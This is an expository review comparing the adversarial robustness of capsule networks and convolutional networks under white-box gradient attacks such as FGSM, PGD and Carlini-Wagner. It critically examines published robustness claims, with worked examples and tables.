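# Adversarial robustness of capsule networks compared with convolutional networks under white-box gradient attacks

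## Capsule networks and gradient attacks

A capsule network is an image classifier that groups its neurons into small sets called capsules. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, but a capsule outputs a vector or a matrix that describes whether an object or part of an object is present in the image, and its position, size or tilt. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) presented the design usually called CapsNet, and *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) presented a second. Both are alternatives to the convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard tool for recognising images.

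An attacker can often make an image classifier answer wrongly by changing every pixel by a barely visible amount, which produces what researchers call an adversarial example. The attacker usually computes the change from the network's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would rise if that pixel became brighter. In the 2018 paper by Hinton and his co-authors, capsule networks kept far more accuracy than a CNN under such attacks. Damaging changes may be rarer for capsule networks, or the attacks may only have missed them. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of both the networks and the attacks. *MSPCaps* (2025) tests a more recent capsule network with two of the same attacks.

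### What capsules add to a convolutional network

A CNN slides small learned filters across the image. At each position, a filter outputs one number, a score for how well the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply further filters to these scores. Many networks also have pooling layers in between, which keep only the highest score in each small neighbourhood. A feature can then shift slightly without changing the result, but the network loses the feature's exact position.

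*Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte et al., 2022), a survey of the field, contrasts capsule and convolutional networks using two properties. A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, as when a classifier still outputs "horse" after the horse in the image moves. It is equivariant if $f(T(x)) = T(f(x))$, so that the network's internal description moves with the horse. Convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations or changes of viewpoint. Capsules are meant to extend equivariance to viewpoint. When a camera moves, the pixels change in complicated ways, but the positions and orientations of a nose and a face relative to the camera change by a simple matrix multiplication, and the relation between the two stays fixed. A network that has learned this relation can therefore predict the face's position and orientation from the nose's. If the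 mouth and the eyes yield the same prediction, there is probably a face.

According to a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, one hope for capsule networks was that they would resist adversarial examples, because representations closer to human perception should be harder to disrupt with changes that humans hardly see. The architecture does not guarantee this resistance, and the survey points out that the learned matrices need not describe real geometry.

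### One image through the 2017 network

CapsNet takes a 28×28 grey image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. A first convolutional layer passes 256 filters of 9×9 pixels over the image and outputs a 20×20 grid with 256 numbers at each position. A second convolutional layer, which moves two positions at a time, reduces this to a 6×6 grid. The 256 numbers at each position of this smaller grid are grouped into 32 capsules of eight numbers each, which makes 1,152 "primary" capsules.

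Above them are ten digit capsules, one for each digit, with 16 numbers each. Every primary capsule makes a prediction for every digit capsule, its vote. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the output of lower capsule $i$, its vote for higher capsule $j$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ is a matrix that the network learns in training and then applies unchanged to every image. The total input to capsule $j$ is a weighted sum of its votes, $\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$. A "squashing" function then turns this sum into the capsule's output $\mathbf{v}_j$:

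$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf{s}_j\|^2}\;\mathbf{s}_j .$$

Squashing keeps the direction of the vector and compresses its length to below 1. It shortens a sum of length 0.1 to 0.01, a sum of length 2 to 0.8, and a sum of length 10 to 0.99. The length represents the probability that the digit is present, and the direction describes properties such as its slant and stroke thickness. The network classifies the image as the digit whose capsule has the longest output.

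The weights $c_{ij}$, called coupling coefficients, are the unusual part. The network does not store them. It works them out afresh for each image by dynamic routing, from scores $b_{ij}$ that start at zero:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})} .$$

For each lower capsule, the coefficients sum to 1 over the higher capsules, so at the start each digit gets a tenth of every primary capsule's vote. After each round, the network adds the scalar product $\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$ to $b_{ij}$. This product is large when the vote points the same way as the higher capsule's output and negative when it points the opposite way. Votes that agree with the output therefore gain weight at the expense of the other digits.

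A small case shows the arithmetic. Take two lower capsules, 1 and 2, and two higher capsules, A and B. Both lower capsules vote $(2,0)$ for A. For B they disagree: capsule 1 votes $(0,2)$ and capsule 2 votes $(0,-1)$. In the first round all coefficients are 0.5. The sum for A is $(2,0)$, which squashing shortens to $(0.8,0)$. The sum for B is $(0,0.5)$, since the votes partly cancel, and squashing leaves $(0,0.2)$. Now the scores change. Both votes for A earn $0.8\times 2 = 1.6$. For B, capsule 1 earns $0.2\times 2 = 0.4$ and capsule 2 earns $0.2\times(-1) = -0.2$. The coefficient from capsule 1 to A rises to $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+e^{0.4}) = 0.77$, and the one from capsule 2 to A rises to 0.86. Three rounds give:

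| Round | Weight of capsule 1's vote for A | Weight of capsule 2's vote for A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.007 |

Plain averaging in the first round already puts A well ahead, and the later rounds mostly push the result toward the extremes. Sabour and colleagues chose three rounds because the scores barely changed after that, and because more rounds tended to make the network overfit, or fit its training images too closely. The benefit of the extra rounds depends on the task. On MNIST, the test error was 0.29% with one round and 0.25% with three, but without the reconstruction network described below, the errors were nearly equal (0.34% and 0.35%). On images of two heavily overlapping digits, using three rounds instead of one cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

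Training uses a margin loss, computed separately for each digit $k$ and then summed:

$$L_k = T_k\,\max(0,\,0.9-\|\mathbf{v}_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\,\max(0,\,\|\mathbf{v}_k\|-0.1)^2 ,$$

with $T_k = 1$ if the digit is in the image and 0 if not. The loss pushes the correct capsule to a length of at least 0.9 and the others to at most 0.1, and beyond those marks it stops pushing. In the example above, if A is the right answer, the loss after three rounds is exactly zero.

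The network also has a decoder, or reconstruction network, that redraws the image. During training, the decoder receives only the 16 numbers of the correct digit capsule, with the other nine capsules set to zero, and passes them through three fully connected layers to produce pixel intensities. The squared difference between the redrawn and original images is multiplied by 0.0005, so that it does not dominate the margin loss, and added to the total loss. This encourages the capsule to encode how the digit looks as well as which digit it is. Researchers later used the same decoder to detect attacked images.

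The comparison CNN in that paper had three convolutional and two fully connected layers before its output. It had 35.4 million parameters, against CapsNet's 8.2 million, and an MNIST error of 0.39%. CapsNet did less well outside clean digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Sabour and colleagues needed an ensemble of seven capsule networks to reach 10.6% error, about the same as the first CNNs applied to that set. They attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in the picture.

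### Matrix capsules and EM routing

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst criticized three features of their first design. It used a vector's length as a probability, so they had to squash the vector, which they came to regard as unprincipled. Its measure of agreement, based on the angle between vectors, barely distinguished good agreement from very good agreement. Its vote matrix between two vectors of $n$ numbers also needed $n^2$ parameters.

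In the 2018 version, each capsule outputs a 4×4 pose matrix $M_i$ and a separate activation $a_i$ between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the part is present. The vote is $V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$, where $W_{ij}$ is a learned 4×4 matrix, so each transformation needs 16 learned weights instead of the 256 needed with 16-dimensional pose vectors.

Routing becomes a search for clusters. Read each vote as a point in a space with 16 dimensions. If many points lie close together, the parts agree on the pose of the whole. The Expectation-Maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard method for fitting bell-shaped clusters to data, alternates between two steps. In the M-step, each higher capsule $j$ takes the votes currently assigned to it, weighted by the assignment $R_{ij}$ and by the activation of the lower capsule, and computes their mean $\mu_j$ and spread $\sigma_j$ in every dimension $h$.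 The mean becomes its pose. Its activation is

$$a_j = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h (\beta_u + \log\sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\big)\Big) ,$$

where training sets $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, and $\lambda$ grows from round to round on a fixed schedule. In the E-step, every lower capsule redistributes its assignment in proportion to $a_j p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability density of its vote under the cluster of capsule $j$. Normally three rounds suffice.

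The $\log\sigma$ term rewards agreement. If two equally weighted votes have the values 1.0 and 1.2 in some dimension, their spread $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\log\sigma$ is −2.3. If the votes are 0 and 4, $\sigma$ is 2 and $\log\sigma$ is 0.7. The capsule's cost per unit of assigned vote is therefore 3.0 higher for the scattered pair in just one of the 16 dimensions. Tighter agreement always lowers the cost further, which was not true of the angle-based measure in the 2017 design.

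Hinton and colleagues built this network for smallNORB, a set of grey stereo photographs of toys in five classes: animals, humans, airplanes, trucks and cars. One convolutional layer leads to a layer of primary capsules, two convolutional capsule layers and finally five class capsules, with routing between every pair of adjacent capsule layers. The loss is the spread loss, which compares the activation $a_t$ of the correct class with that of every wrong class:

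$$L = \sum_{i\neq t} \max\big(0,\; m-(a_t-a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The margin $m$ grows from 0.2 to 0.9 during training, because a large margin at the start can leave some capsules permanently inactive. The capsule network, with 310,000 parameters, had an error rate of 1.8% on the test images. The baseline CNN, with 4.2 million parameters, had an error rate of 5.2% after an extensive search over its settings. The two networks in the robustness comparison differed in size and loss as well as in routing.

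### The rules for an attack

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is in effect a manual for testing robustness. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and every parameter, and can compute any gradient. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows less and may see only the network's outputs for chosen images. Few real attackers have white-box access, but it has become the most common setting in research because it allows the strongest attacks, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

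An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as making a 3 pass for a 7, which is harder. The attacker also has a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest permitted change $\delta$ to the image, and three ways of measuring size are common:

- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$.
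- $L_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_0$, the number of pixels changed, however strongly.

*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) allowed an $L_\infty$ change of 0.031 and an $L_2$ change of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The $L_\infty$ limit is about eight of the 255 brightness steps. $L_\infty$ limits on MNIST are often far larger, such as 0.25, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

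Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack with a given budget. Ideally, it would be measured under the worst permitted change to each image, but nobody can usually compute that exactly for networks of realistic size. An actual attack may miss some damaging changes, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy for the same images and budget. A low figure therefore shows that the network is vulnerable, but a high figure may reflect either a robust network or a weak attack. One well-known cause of misleadingly high figures is gradient masking, in which the gradients point the attack in the wrong direction even though damaging changes exist.

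### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the image $x$, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. For a targeted version one takes the loss for the desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it. Software such as the CleverHans library, documented in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), can also clip the result so that it remains a valid image.

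For example, a linear classifier might compute the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ from a three-pixel image and output "yes" if the score is positive. For the image $x = (0.6,\,0.3,\,0.5)$, the score is $1.2 - 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8$, and "yes" is correct. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $(-0.62,\,0.93,\,-0.31)$, which has signs $(-,+,-)$. Moving each pixel by the full budget of 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives $x' = (0.4,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. The new score is $0.8 - 1.5 + 0.3 = -0.4$, so the output changes to "no". Brightening all three pixels by 0.2 would have changed each pixel by the same amount but left the score at 0.8.

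For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget lowers the score more. The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.2\times 6 = 1.2$, and any budget above $0.8/6 \approx 0.133$ flips the answer. Tiny changes work on real images because those images have many pixels. With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

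They then argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around each image. FGSM fools many deep networks, which supports the argument, but direct measurement is evidence against it. Networks built from common components divide the space of images into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that the two usually lie in different regions, and that the output bends more often along that line than along a random one. One large step on a nonlinear model is therefore a guess based on the slope at the starting point.

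### Many small steps

The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\} .$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid brightness range. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1/255 of that range. The experiments also included a targeted form of the attack, which aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On a data set with a thousand classes, an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another.

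One comparison of the attacks used 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of a large CNN at the smallest budget, but increasing the budget had little further effect over a wide range. FGSM changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so larger budgets increasingly obscure the picture with noise. The iterated attacks found finer changes and caused more errors at moderate budgets.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the image itself:

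$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big) .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is the projection back onto it. With an $L_\infty$ budget, this projection is the same clipping as before, so the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without the random start. The attacker can restart from many random points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

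Mądry and colleagues treated FGSM as a crude way, and PGD as a more careful way, to find the permitted $\delta$ with the largest loss $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They tested conventional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their findings do not necessarily carry over to capsule networks, which recompute their routing weights for every image.

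### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to cause a misclassification with a perturbation no larger than a fixed limit. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and evaluators report its average or median size, or count the images for which it exceeds a threshold.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that treats the network as linear at each step. It moves the image to the nearest boundary with another class under that approximation, then repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. The total change is lengthened by 2% to push the image past the boundary. One step is enough for a linear classifier. In the three-pixel example, that step would change the image by $(-0.11,\,0.17,\,-0.06)$, an $L_2$ distance of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the smallest successful FGSM step. The gap is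 wider on deep networks. For a small CNN on MNIST, *DeepFool* reports that FGSM needed changes five times as large as DeepFool's when FGSM's budget was set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool is untargeted and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools the network.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is slower and usually stronger. It minimises the size of the change to the image plus a penalty that is positive until the desired wrong class has the highest score. A constant sets the balance between the two. If it is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest constant that works, running up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values. The penalty uses the raw class scores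 that enter the last layer, because the probabilities that leave it barely change when a confidently classified image is altered slightly, which gives the optimiser almost no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded on every image.

### Applying these attacks to capsules

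All of these methods run on capsule networks without modification, since every operation in routing has a gradient. Training passes gradients back through the unrolled routing rounds, and the attacker continues the calculation to the input pixels.

The attacker must choose a loss, and the network's own training loss can be a bad choice. In the routing example, capsule A ended with length 0.94 and B with 0.007. If A is correct, the margin loss and its gradient are both zero. An FGSM step computed from this loss would leave the image unchanged, and the network would score as robust. The spread loss has the same flat region once the correct class leads every other by the full margin. Gu and colleagues instead use the logarithm of each capsule's length as its class score and apply the cross-entropy loss customary for CNNs. In the example, this gives class A a probability of $0.937/(0.937+0.007)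 = 0.992$. The loss is then only about 0.008, but its gradient is not zero.

The other practical difference is that a thorough attack takes considerably more computing time on a capsule network than on a CNN. Routing is the most computationally demanding part of a capsule network, and an iterated attack has to run it forwards and backwards at every step. Common software adds to the time because its developers have tuned it for the operations of standard networks. A single FGSM step takes little computing time on either type of network.

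## Studies that found capsule networks more robust

Most of the evidence in favour of capsule networks comes from tests with a single-step gradient attack, sometimes supplemented by a short iterated attack. The researchers who ran these tests found capsule networks more robust but disagree about why. Some credit the agreement between capsules' votes, while others removed agreement from the network and measured a larger advantage over CNNs.

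### Matrix capsules on smallNORB

Hinton and colleagues attacked a matrix capsule network and a baseline CNN they had trained on smallNORB, a collection of toy photographs. The CNN had two convolutional layers with max pooling, a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons and one output for each of the five classes. It had more than 13 times as many parameters as the capsule network but made almost three times as many errors on the unaltered test images. The test set held 24,300 stereo pairs of 25 toys that did not appear in the training images, each photographed from 162 camera positions under six kinds of lighting.

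They chose FGSM because epsilon is its only setting and because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which suits it to comparing networks whose gradients differ greatly in size.

The five classes are equally common, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Under untargeted FGSM, the capsule network's accuracy never dropped below that level, while a perturbation budget of 0.2 was enough to push the CNN's accuracy well below it. Accuracy below chance means that the attack steered the network toward wrong answers as well as obscuring the image. In the targeted version, Hinton and his co-authors aimed at each of the five classes in turn and averaged the success rates, and the capsule network was again harder to fool. The Basic Iterative Method gave the same ranking, though the paper doesn't report the number or size of the steps.

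In this experiment, the researchers rescaled each image to a mean brightness of zero and a variance of one before it entered either network. An epsilon of 0.2 is therefore about a fifth of the standard deviation of that image's own pixel values, not a fifth of the range from black to white. If an image's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the permitted change is 0.04, or about ten of the 255 brightness steps. For an image with half the contrast, it is about five. The rescaling doesn't bias the comparison between the networks, because both received the same images, but readers can't directly compare these epsilon values with those in most MNIST or CIFAR-10 studies.

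Hinton and colleagues also checked whether the attack had failed because of numerical instability in the gradient calculation, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had shown in 2017 can account for some apparent robustness. If a gradient value is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM doesn't change that pixel. The capsule network's gradients contained a smaller percentage of zeros than the CNN's. The capsule network's gradients were about two orders of magnitude smaller than the CNN's, while the gap in Brendel and Bethge's case was 16 orders of magnitude.

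These checks suggest that the gradient had not vanished. They also make it unlikely that the flat region of the spread loss explains the result, because every image in that region would have added an all-zero gradient to the count. However, a gradient that is non-zero at every pixel can still be a poor guide to how the loss changes over a full step. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), untargeted FGSM fooled a capsule network on 11% of MNIST images, and PGD with the same perturbation budget fooled it on 99%.

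The last test in the 2018 paper used no gradients from the capsule network. The researchers computed adversarial images on one CNN and showed them to the capsule network and to a different CNN. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second CNN, so whatever protected it against attacks using its own gradients gave it no special protection against transferred images. Because the paper reports no accuracy figures for this test, it is unclear whether the transferred images reduced the capsule network's accuracy more than FGSM images computed on the capsule network itself. A larger reduction would have been a clear sign of gradient masking.

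Hinton and colleagues attacked the fully trained networks without first matching their error rates on clean images. They did match error rates in a separate experiment on unfamiliar camera angles, by stopping the capsule network's training early, when its error on familiar angles equalled the CNN's 3.7%. The capsule network then had an error rate of 13.5% on new horizontal angles, compared with 20% for the CNN.

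The paper does not explain the robustness result separately, but its account of routing suggests an explanation. An ordinary neuron compares its input with stored weights, so an attacker can add up many tiny changes in the direction of those weights, as in the three-pixel example. A capsule compares the incoming votes with one another and becomes active only if many of them coincide in 16 dimensions. Stray votes rarely coincide by chance. For example, if two unrelated votes have a one in ten chance of lying close together in any single dimension, and the dimensions are independent, they have a one in $10^{16}$ chance of lying close together in all of them. Votes distorted by noise should therefore lose their influence.

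This is a good argument about random noise, but adversarial changes are not random. The gradient passes through the routing procedure, so an attacker can use it to look for changes that move many votes together.

### Capsules that route themselves

Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, compared capsules with CNNs on much more equal terms by building all the networks on the same base. They took ResNet-20, a CNN with 19 convolutional layers, and replaced only its last two layers, which pool the features and classify the image, with capsule layers. They compared the result with the original ResNet-20 and with a second CNN that had an extra convolutional layer instead of pooling, to see whether additional parameters alone would bring the same benefit. They chose ResNet-20 because in preliminary trials it beat shallower capsule networks even at recognising objects from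 new viewpoints, which was supposed to be the capsules' strength.

They also proposed to drop agreement. In their "self-routing", each lower capsule $i$ passes its own output $\mathbf{u}_i$ through a small learned layer, which fixes how the capsule divides its vote. The activation $a_j$ of a higher capsule is then a weighted average:

$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_i^{\text{route}}\,\mathbf{u}_i\big)_j , \qquad a_j = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\,a_i}{\sum_i a_i} .$$

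Softmax, which dynamic routing also uses, turns scores into shares that sum to 1. Suppose capsule 1 has an activation of 0.9 and gives 80% of its vote to class A and 20% to class B, while capsule 2 has an activation of 0.3 and gives 20% to A and 80% to B. Class A gets $(0.9\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2)/1.2 = 0.65$ and class B gets 0.35. The capsules disagree, but neither adjusts its shares in response, and there are no further rounds.

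On unaltered images, the choice of final layers made only a modest difference. Hahn and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and averaged five training runs for each network. These are the results with a single routing step:

| Final layers on the shared base | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | SVHN error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (original ResNet-20) | 0.3 | 7.94% | 3.55% |
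| Extra convolution | 0.9 | 10.01% | 3.98% |
| Dynamic routing | 5.8 | 8.46% | 3.49% |
| EM routing | 0.9 | 10.25% | 3.85% |
| Self-routing | 0.9 | 8.17% | 3.34% |

They then attacked every network with targeted and untargeted FGSM at a budget of 0.1. They measured how often the attack succeeded on images the network had originally classified correctly, so a lower clean error gave no direct advantage. Both CNNs were significantly easier to fool than the capsule networks, and the self-routing network was the hardest. The CNN with the extra convolution had as many parameters as the self-routing network, so size alone does not explain the gap between those two. However, the budget was large. If pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, it would be about 25 brightness steps, three times what Gu, Wu and Tresp later allowed on the same photographs, and FGSM becomes cruder as its single step gets longer.

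Hahn and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the robustness of capsule networks. Agreement may filter out noisy votes, and specialization may also help. Each capsule works from its own group of features, like a subnetwork in a "mixture of experts", a model that combines specialized subnetworks and weights them differently for each input. A single capsule is a weaker classifier than a whole convolutional layer, but the errors of many capsules can cancel when the network averages their predictions. Self-routing, which keeps specialization but removes agreement, did better under attack than dynamic or EM routing.

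Adding capsules to each layer made the self-routing network harder to fool, while adding a second routing layer helped only against the untargeted attack. With dynamic and EM routing, more capsules often made the network easier to fool. The additional votes should have made the true cluster easier to find if agreement were an effective filter. Hahn et al. concluded that clustering works poorly when a large share of the votes is noisy, because both methods assume that good votes form a cluster of a simple shape.

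In trained networks tested on clean smallNORB images, replacing the computed routing weights with equal weights at test time lowered accuracy only from 91.48% to 90.76% with dynamic routing and from 86.52% to 85.70% with EM routing. Agreement therefore contributed little to these predictions, which hints that averaging may explain the robustness too. Like the argument from coincidence, however, this explanation assumes independent errors. If 32 capsules make independent errors of equal size, averaging reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. An attack computed from the gradient of the whole network pushes all 32 toward the same wrong answer, so their errors do not cancel.

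Besides FGSM, the researchers ran the Basic Iterative Method and, while the paper was under review, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which uses gradients to pick out the most influential pixels. Again, the self-routing network was the most robust to the saliency map attack. But the researchers expected capsule networks to be more robust to attacks of this kind than to DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest successful change. If the advantage does shrink when the attacker searches more carefully, that would fit poorly with the idea that damaging changes are rare.

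### Graph pooling in place of routing

Gu and Tresp (2021), in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, removed routing as well but put a different filter in its place. They treated all primary capsules of one type, which sit at different positions in the image, as the nodes of a graph. The connection between two nodes depends on the distance between their positions $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$:

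$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big) .$$

With $\sigma = 1$, direct neighbours have a connection of 0.61 and capsules two positions apart 0.14. The network then computes how much attention each class should pay to each capsule, and adds up the capsules accordingly:

$$\mathbf{Att} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W}) , \qquad \mathbf{S} = \mathbf{Att}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X} ,$$

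where $\mathbf{X}$ holds the transformed capsules and $\mathbf{W}$ is learned. It does this separately for each capsule type, averages the results and squashes them into class capsules.

In dynamic routing, the weights from each lower capsule sum to 1 across the classes, so a capsule that has detected a patch of background must still contribute to at least one class. In graph pooling, the attention weights for each class sum to 1 across the lower capsules, so a background capsule can have almost no weight in any class. Gu and Tresp credited the robustness of their network to this filtering of noisy features. They also observed that the attention fell on parts that a person would find informative, such as the noses of dogs and the wings of planes.

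The graph capsule network used the same ResNet-20 base as Hahn and colleagues' network, and it gives the best-matched comparison with a CNN among these studies. It had 0.28 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 error of 7.99%, while the original ResNet-20 had 0.27 million parameters and an error of 7.94%. Differences in size or clean accuracy therefore cannot explain a difference in how the two perform under attack.

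Gu and Tresp used five budgets, from 0.01 to 0.05, and tested the Carlini-Wagner attack as well as FGSM. Capsule networks with all three kinds of routing were on the whole harder to fool than the CNNs, and the graph network was harder still. With the largest budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed all of the CNNs' predictions but not all of the capsule networks'. This is some evidence against the expectation that the capsule networks' advantage would disappear under an optimization attack. However, Gu and Tresp ran both attacks on every network with the default settings of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which doesn't ensure that the attacks are equally effective on all of them. Settings that suit an ordinary CNN may leave the search unfinished on a network with attention, squashing and a margin loss.

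Gu and Tresp concluded that the advantages of capsule networks cannot come from routing, even though routing is a fundamental part of the design. Together with the self-routing result, this weakens the argument that routing by agreement filters out attacks, because two groups removed that mechanism and FGSM succeeded less often than before. Specialization and attention may be better filters, or each redesign may have made the gradient less useful for a single-step attack. FGSM success rates would look the same in either case.

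### Recent networks tested in the same way

FGSM is still a common test. The capsule network in *MSPCaps* takes features at three scales from a residual CNN base. It gives weight to votes on which the finer and coarser scales agree, using a single round. The larger version, with 10.9 million parameters, classifies 92.88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The tiny version, with 344,300 parameters, reaches 88.71%, compared with 74.88% for the original CapsNet after retraining.

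Under FGSM and a ten-step Basic Iterative Method, the large version kept a high accuracy as the budget grew. The tiny version lost a lead of almost 14 points over the original CapsNet and fell below it at budgets above 0.01. *MSPCaps* attributes this to the tiny version's small number of parameters. Since the two versions differ mainly in size, the capsule design alone evidently does not ensure robustness. The test included no CNN, so the large version's result might reflect its capsules or simply a bigger and more accurate network.

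Nguyen, Khan and Khalil (2025), in *CapsFake*, applied capsule networks to a security problem, detecting photographs altered with AI editing tools that follow typed instructions such as "remove the hat". Their network combines visual features from a large pretrained CNN, features of a text caption, and the image's frequency spectrum, which can expose traces of artificial editing. It turns each of the three into 64 capsules of eight numbers each, then uses three rounds of dynamic routing to connect these 192 capsules to two output capsules, one for real images and one for manipulated ones.

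The attack targeted only the manipulated images in the test set of MagicBrush, a collection of edited photographs. The metric was recall, the share of these images that a detector still flags. PGD ran for ten iterations with a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one brightness step.

| Detector | Recall, no attack | Recall under FGSM | Recall under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFake | 100% | 100% | 96.82% |
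| ObjectFormer | 92.52% | 91.59% | 80.93% |
| DCT | 96.26% | 88.41% | 90.28% |
| UnivCLIP | 71.21% | 63.81% | 70.84% |
| UnivConv2B | 94.58% | 15.33% | 51.03% |
| DE-FAKE | 92.34% | 13.83% | 17.38% |

Nguyen and colleagues repeat the 2018 argument, attributing the result to capsules that encode rich information and to routing that filters out inconsistent or noisy features. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of the capsules, because CapsFake also differs in its inputs from the detectors it was compared with. The DCT detector, which relies on the frequency spectrum and has no capsules, also lost little recall. They removed inputs one at a time only on unattacked images from another collection, and they never attacked a version of CapsFake with ordinary layers in place of the capsules.

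The PGD results are odd because PGD should be the stronger attack, yet four of the five rival detectors did better under it than under FGSM. UnivConv2B's recall rose from 15.33% under FGSM to 51.03% under PGD. The likely cause is PGD's step size of 0.008, which is larger than the whole budget of 0.005. The attack started from the unaltered image, so its first step overshot the limit and was projected back to 0.005 per pixel, which produced exactly the FGSM image. From there, a pixel at the upper limit whose gradient changes sign jumps to 0.003 below its original value, and the attack can never make a finer adjustment. If the attack had kept the most effective of its ten images, it would have done at least as well as FGSM against every detector.

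CapsFake's score may also overstate its robustness. The attacks used each detector's own loss, and CapsFake trains with a margin loss. The gradient of that loss is zero for any fake that the network recognises with enough confidence, so neither FGSM nor PGD without a random start can change the image. This could explain why CapsFake's recall was exactly 100% both before and after FGSM, though a truly robust detector could also produce that result.

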